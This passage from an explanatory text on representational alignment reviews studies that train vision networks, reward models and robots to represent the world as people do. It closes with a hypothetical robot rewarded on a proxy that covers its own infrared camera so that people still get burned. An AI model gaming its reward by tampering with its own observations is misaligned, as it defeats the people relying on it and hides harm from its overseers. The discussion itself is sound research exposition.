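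The conflicting results may partly reflect what each probe learned. A probe trained on simple statements can use truth, but it can also use familiarity, popular opinion or the model's confidence, because all of these usually agree with the labels. Testing it on more simple statements would not show which one it uses. To find out, researchers need questions that most people get wrong but someone can check, or models with known errors, such as those Mallen and colleagues studied. Neither covers the vault case, where the predictor encodes something nobody can check.

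## Making networks represent the world as people do, and what that may lose

Researchers can use probes to look for the concept people meant in a representation the network has already learned. They can also change the representation itself so that the features people notice become more prominent. This might help because classifiers and reward models tend to rely on whichever predictive features are most available. Researchers usually measure the result by representational alignment, the degree to which two systems, such as a network and a person, treat the same things as similar.

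### Which of three is the odd one out

Most people would struggle to put a number on how similar a lizard is to a dog, but they can easily pick the odd one out of a lizard, a dog and a leaf. Choosing the leaf implies that the lizard and the dog are the most similar pair. THINGS, a public collection of such judgements, contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects.

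Researchers can work out a network's choice from its representations of the three pictures. They measure the similarity S of two pictures by multiplying their representations number by number and adding up the products. The probability that the network pairs the lizard with the dog is then

e^S(lizard, dog) / (e^S(lizard, dog) + e^S(lizard, leaf) + e^S(dog, leaf))

Suppose the similarities are 2 for lizard and dog, 3 for lizard and leaf, and 0 for dog and leaf. The network then has a 71% probability of pairing the lizard with the leaf and a 26% probability of pairing it with the dog. If a person chose the leaf as the odd one out, the loss on that choice is 1.35. Training might change the first two similarities to 3 and 1, which would raise the probability of the person's answer to 84% and lower the loss to 0.17.

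A real network has made the mistake in this example. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found that a standard image classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the pictures shared textures, colours or backgrounds.

### A teacher that imitates human judgements

Millions of human choices about 1,854 pictures are too few to retrain a large network on varied images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues used them to train a teacher network. They then used that network to generate judgments about many more pictures.

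They started with SigLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, and learned a single linear transformation of its representations:

x′ = Wx + b

Here x is SigLIP's representation of a picture, and W and b are the numbers to be learned. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling, so that pictures that were near neighbours mostly remained so. People often disagree about the odd one out, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the share of people who would choose each of the three options. The teacher learned to match these estimated shares instead of a single answer. Its agreement with people's choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the highest possible score of about 66.7%.

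Next, they sorted the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters using the teacher's representations. They drew 10 million sets of three pictures, two from one cluster and one from another, and used the teacher to assign a probability to each possible pair in a set.

Finally, they fine-tuned other vision networks, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q the student's, the training minimised

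average over sets of [sum over the three pairs of p × ln(p / q)] + λ × (squared change in the student's weights)

The first part is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. The second discourages the student from losing what it had already learned.

### What the students gained

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The largest gains were on sets of three pictures from broadly different categories, where an ImageNet classifier's agreement with people rose from 36.1% to 65.7%. Agreement rose from 57.4% to 68.6% for DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without labels. Both final figures are higher than the 61.9% agreement among people. Networks can exceed that figure because the reference answer was the majority choice of five people, and a network that imitates the average person can match a majority more often than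 an individual does.

Gains were smaller on sets from a single category, where DINOv2 rose from 57.7% to about 62%. When two pictures came from one category and the third from another, networks trained on category labels were already close to the human level.

The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. Before the training, a network's uncertainty about a set from different categories was almost unrelated to how long people took to answer. Afterwards, the correlation was about 0.5.

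These new tests used ImageNet pictures, as the fine-tuning had, so they may overstate how well the students agree with people. But agreement also improved on older collections of human judgements, in which people rated pairs of pictures or arranged them on a screen. The largest reported gain there, a more than 14-fold rise in correlation, is less impressive than it sounds. The correlation must have started below about 0.07, because it cannot exceed 1.

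The training also helped with ordinary classification. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave four networks a single labelled example of each class in ten collections of pictures, and accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. All the networks improved on the BREEDS tests, in which the training and test pictures show different kinds of the same category. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

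These results suggest that human similarity judgements contain information that ordinary training misses. They are less direct evidence about shortcuts, because BREEDS changes which kinds of animal or object appear but does not deliberately reverse a misleading cue. The researchers also looked at cases where an aligned network disagreed with a similar network that relied more on superficial style. Every participant agreed with the aligned network more often than with the other one.

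Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores context, although what counts as similar depends on the purpose. A kitchen knife belongs with a spoon when someone is laying a table and with a razor when someone is making a house safe for a toddler. They also note that people and cultures differ, and that human judgement has flaws that may be better left out of a technical system. These flaws matter for learning what people want, because a network trained on people's similarity judgements about statements would probably learn to group convincing falsehoods with truths.

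### Looking where people look

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used data from an online game called ClickMe, in which people revealed the parts of a photograph that they thought would best help a partner recognise the object. Averaging their clicks gives a map of which parts people consider important, and the game had produced maps for nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures. The researchers mapped what mattered to each network by computing how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. They then measured how closely the two maps matched, with 100% meaning that a network agreed with people as well as two groups of people agreed with each other.

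The best of 84 networks scored only 38% for agreement with people. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, no better than a network with 63% accuracy. Half the networks did no better than the average of all the human maps, which is the same for every picture and mostly favours the centre. Among the more accurate networks, those with higher accuracy tended to agree less with people. Fel and colleagues suspect that the accuracy gains came at least partly from shortcuts in ImageNet.

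They then added the mismatch between the maps to the training loss:

loss = classification loss + λ₁ × (difference between the network's map and the human map) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

The method compares both sharp and blurred versions of the maps, and counts only the regions with above-average importance in each map. With this training, a vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by about 4%. Agreement also rose for three other networks, although one barely gained in accuracy.

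This success was partly to be expected, because the training optimised the same kind of map that the researchers used to measure agreement. A network could also rely on the same region as people but use the information there differently. Fel and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. Each picture revealed between 1% and 100% of its most important pixels. As more pixels appeared, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose in much the same way as people's, while the original transformer needed more pixels to reach the same accuracy. The retrained transformer had not been trained on this task, so the retraining had changed more than its maps.

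### Teaching a robot what matters before what is wanted

A similar approach can help a robot learn a person's wishes. Suppose a woman guides a robot arm so that a cup of coffee stays away from her laptop. Her demonstration also fits a preference for upright cups or for curved movements. If the robot has to learn both which features matter and how she weighs them from a few demonstrations, it can easily choose the wrong explanation.

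Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, separate the two problems. To teach the feature "close to the laptop", the woman places the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She gives no numbers, but the feature's value should be lower at each position than at all earlier ones, so a movement recorded as 31 positions provides 465 pairwise comparisons. After a few such movements the robot has learned the feature, and it then needs only a demonstration or a correction to learn how much the feature matters.

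The robot can also detect when it lacks a feature. When someone pushes its arm, it calculates the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on its existing features. If the actual push was much stronger, the person was probably correcting something those features don't capture, and the robot prompts the person to teach it the missing feature.

Bobu and colleagues compared this method with one that learns the reward directly from demonstrations and the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects. In three tasks where the robot lacked one feature, their method learned a reward closer to the true one, whatever the amount of data. When the robot had to learn everything from the beginning, the direct method eventually did well when only height above the table mattered, but it did worse than their method when two or three features mattered.

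They also asked 12 novices to teach features to a simulated arm using a mouse. The features they taught were much closer to an expert's than to random ones. When the robot lacked only one feature, learning it from novices still beat the direct method, even though that method had expert demonstrations. The results were less clear when the robot had to build the whole reward from novice-taught features.

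The method does not remove all misleading correlations. The arm's position and orientation were correlated in the data, which made it hard to train on both, so the researchers decided in advance which was relevant and gave the robot only that one.

### When people cannot name the features

People can't always list what they care about. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, therefore show people three robot movements and ask which two are most alike. Suppose movements A and B both keep the cup far from the laptop by different routes, while C stays close to A's route but passes over the laptop. A person who cares about the laptop will pair A with B. Training then pushes down

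max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + margin, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two representations. If d(A, B) is 4, d(A, C) is 1 and the margin is 1, the loss is 4. If training reverses the two distances, the loss is zero. The robot then learns a reward from ordinary preferences between movements, using the Bradley-Terry formula on top of this representation.

In simulations, a program answered the questions about similarity using four features that the robot could not see directly. For a robot arm described by 2,037 numbers, 100 answers were too few to help. With 1,000 answers, the representation predicted the four features better than any alternative, and rewards learned from it were more accurate on new comparisons.

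One alternative was to learn the representation from the same number of preference comparisons. This often did worse than a random, untrained representation. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the network had learned features from the preferences that were merely correlated with what the simulated people wanted. If the same is true of reward models for language, a representation learned from preferences on one task could be a poor starting point for another.

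Ten people then answered 100 questions about similarity and 100 about preferences. The representation learned from their similarity judgements was about twice as good as a random one at predicting the two features that mattered. It also helped predict the preferences of a person whose similarity judgements had not contributed to it, so a group could share the work of teaching a robot.

But the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. The task had only two relevant features, and the researchers had explained both to the participants beforehand, so it is unclear whether the method can discover features people have not been told about. Participants also found it hard to choose when the two features supported different answers. Some judged the same movements differently depending on the viewing angle, a milder form of the problem with the gripper that only seemed to hold an object.

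### Shared concepts and human values

Human-like representations can also help agents learn moral judgements. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested agents on a multi-armed bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions and learns from the reward for each. The actions were described in text, and the rewards were based on human judgements of ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness. Agents whose representations were more like people's generalised better and explored more safely, probably because an agent that represents lying to a friend and deceiving a colleague as similar can learn to avoid both after a bad experience with one.

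The reward in this task was the human judgement itself, so the experiment shows how a human-like representation helps an agent learn people's judgements, but not what happens when those judgements are mistaken.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system may misread what people want if it ignores the concepts they use. Suppose a visitor puts a plastic bottle in a bin meant for paper because she doesn't know that the bins differ. An observer who assumes she does know will conclude that she wants plastic mixed with paper. The paper proposes inferring a person's concepts and values together. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the visitor's missing concept is part of the planner, and an observer who leaves it out will infer the wrong goal. Inferring concepts as well as values adds another unknown, so the method needs assumptions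 about which concepts people are likely to have.

### How much likeness, and of which kind

More human-like representations do not always work better. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 vision models and found that those most and least aligned with people learned better from a few examples than those in between. A model can therefore learn well from a few examples without representing the world as people do. Because the study compared different models, it does not show that training a very unhuman model to be more human-like would make it worse before making it better. But it does suggest that developers should not expect every small gain in alignment to improve learning.

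Which network is most human-like also depends on the test. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of one design both to classify pictures and to model which pictures are likely to occur. A setting α controlled the balance, from 0 for classification alone to 1 for modelling alone. On six comparisons with people, the most human-like networks had settings in between. The best value was about 0.3 for relying on the regions people consider important, about 0.8 for being unsure about the same pictures as people, and mostly 0.5 to 0.6 for the rest. A developer who chose α using one test would therefore get a network that was less human-like than it could be on another.

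The result is weakest for the preference for shape over texture, which kept rising as α increased. The score at α = 1 is unreliable because that network never learned to classify. Even the best networks followed shape only about 70% of the time, well below the rate for people.

How closely a network agrees with people can also depend on which layer researchers examine. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) reports that agreement peaked in the last layer of every convolutional network tested, but in the middle layers of vision transformers trained on pictures with text.

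If more capable networks represented the world more as people do, their features should also be easier for people to understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this with 377 people and six vision transformers. They used sparse autoencoders to split each network's activations into features, and showed people pictures that strongly activated a feature. In one task, people clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected the feature to be active. In another, they described the feature in words.

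On the clicking task, where guessing would score 50, an older type of network trained on category labels scored 86. Four newer general-purpose networks of about the same size, including CLIP and DINOv2, scored between 71 and 80, and their features were also harder to describe. People felt most confident about DINOv2's features even though it had the lowest clicking score, so researchers' confidence that they understand a feature is a poor guide to whether they do.

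Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between how readable a network's features were and how well it classified pictures. With only six networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 to be significant, so a moderate relation in either direction remains possible. Agreement with people on which regions of a picture matter did not predict readability either. Features were easier to understand when they were active in a small part of the picture, and in networks whose judgements of broad similarity agreed with people's on THINGS. Training on odd-one-out choices might therefore make features more readable, but nobody has shown this.

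### Artefacts and real discoveries

These methods all treat people as the standard. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, questions the assumption that a feature people cannot recognise is a mistake.

Buckner starts from a puzzle posed by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. We expect future emeralds to be green, but it is hard to explain what justifies this. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped our sense of similarity, and that tracking properties such as green helped our ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives us some reason to trust the features we notice, but no reason to think they are the only useful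 ones. Some birds see colours that people can't, and their plumage has real patterns that are invisible to us.

A feature can be useful for prediction and still mislead. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light came from, but its shape comes from the camera, not the scene. Similarly, when engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the approximation overshoots beside the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. Buckner calls such features artefacts. Whether a feature counts as one depends partly on the purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

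Buckner proposes three ways to tell whether a feature is an artefact or a real discovery. Researchers can trace which part of a network's design produces the feature, check whether very different methods also find it, and test whether acting on it changes the thing it is supposed to describe.

Checking with other methods helps rule out a quirk of one network, but not a shortcut in the data, such as the metal markers in hospital X-rays, so researchers also need to use data from different sources.

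### Race in X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a difficult case for these tests. Networks learned to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which clinical experts generally cannot do. Their AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from sources outside the training data, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

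This result holds up on other data, so it could not come from a quirk of one network or hospital. Its source has been harder to find. Obvious candidates such as body mass index (0.55), the diseases patients had (0.61) and breast density (0.61) predicted race far less well than the images did. The networks could still predict race when the researchers filtered fine or coarse detail out of the images. Because researchers don't know which property of the image carries the information, they cannot easily alter that property alone and see what changes.

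The pattern is real, in that it predicts the race patients report, but that does not make it suitable for diagnosis. If one group has historically been underdiagnosed, a network trained on those diagnoses could lower its average loss by using race, and would then repeat the error. A doctor checking the image could not see this. However, as with the hospital in the pneumonia study, a network that can detect race does not necessarily rely on it for a diagnosis.

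### Chess concepts that people could learn

The evidence from chess is more encouraging. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that represent concepts people do not already use. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and it contained information missing from human games.

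They then tested the remaining concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions of the same kind. All four improved. The study is small, and some of the gain could have come from practice. But it is good evidence that at least some unfamiliar features reflect knowledge people had missed, since the grandmasters could use what they learned to find better moves.

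If developers had forced AlphaZero to represent chess as people do, it might not have learned these concepts. In *Beneficial Misalignment*, a post on the blog of Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, Brian Cheung (2026) argues more generally that an AI system made to process information as people do can be no better than people. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo won a game against Lee Sedol with the help of a move that a person would have had about a one in 10,000 chance of playing. Cheung argues that developers should align a system's outcomes with human goals instead of aligning its features with human features.

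Judging a system by its outcomes works well for Go because the rules determine who won, however strange the system's reasoning. It also works for a new drug if a trial can show that patients recover. But when the goal is an honest answer or a considerate robot, the system usually has to learn from human judgements which outcomes are good, and the part that scores outcomes may then learn unintended features too.

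### Predicting the world and defining what someone wants

An unfamiliar feature can therefore be useful for predicting the world but wrong as a definition of what someone wants. Suppose a household robot has an infrared camera that shows which cups are hot enough to burn someone. People can't see infrared, but the robot should use it to predict burns. Now suppose a reward model learns that people preferred clips without a certain infrared pattern. In the training data, the pattern's absence may predict their choices as well as "nobody gets burned" does. But a robot rewarded for the pattern's absence could cover its own camera, and anyone who picked up a hot cup would still get burned.

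Testing predictions can show that the infrared pattern helps to predict burns, but not whether the person cares about the pattern itself. Human similarity judgements are more relevant to that question, which is the best argument for using them in reward learning, even though they may be a poor guide to physics or chess.

Representations trained on people's similarity judgments can still leave out something important. Bobu and colleagues' method makes the representations of two movements more similar when people judge the movements to be alike, then keeps the representation fixed while the robot learns the reward. If people watching the clips cannot tell a hot cup from a cold one, the training may erase that difference, and the robot could not recover it from later preferences. Muttenthaler and colleagues' penalty on changing the student network's weights makes such losses less likely but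 doesn't rule them out.

The robot might avoid this loss by keeping the full representation for predicting consequences and using the human-like one only to score them. It could then use infrared to foresee a burn and describe the burn to the person in familiar terms. This requires a reliable translation from the robot's features into human ones, which is the same problem as in the example of the diamond in the vault.
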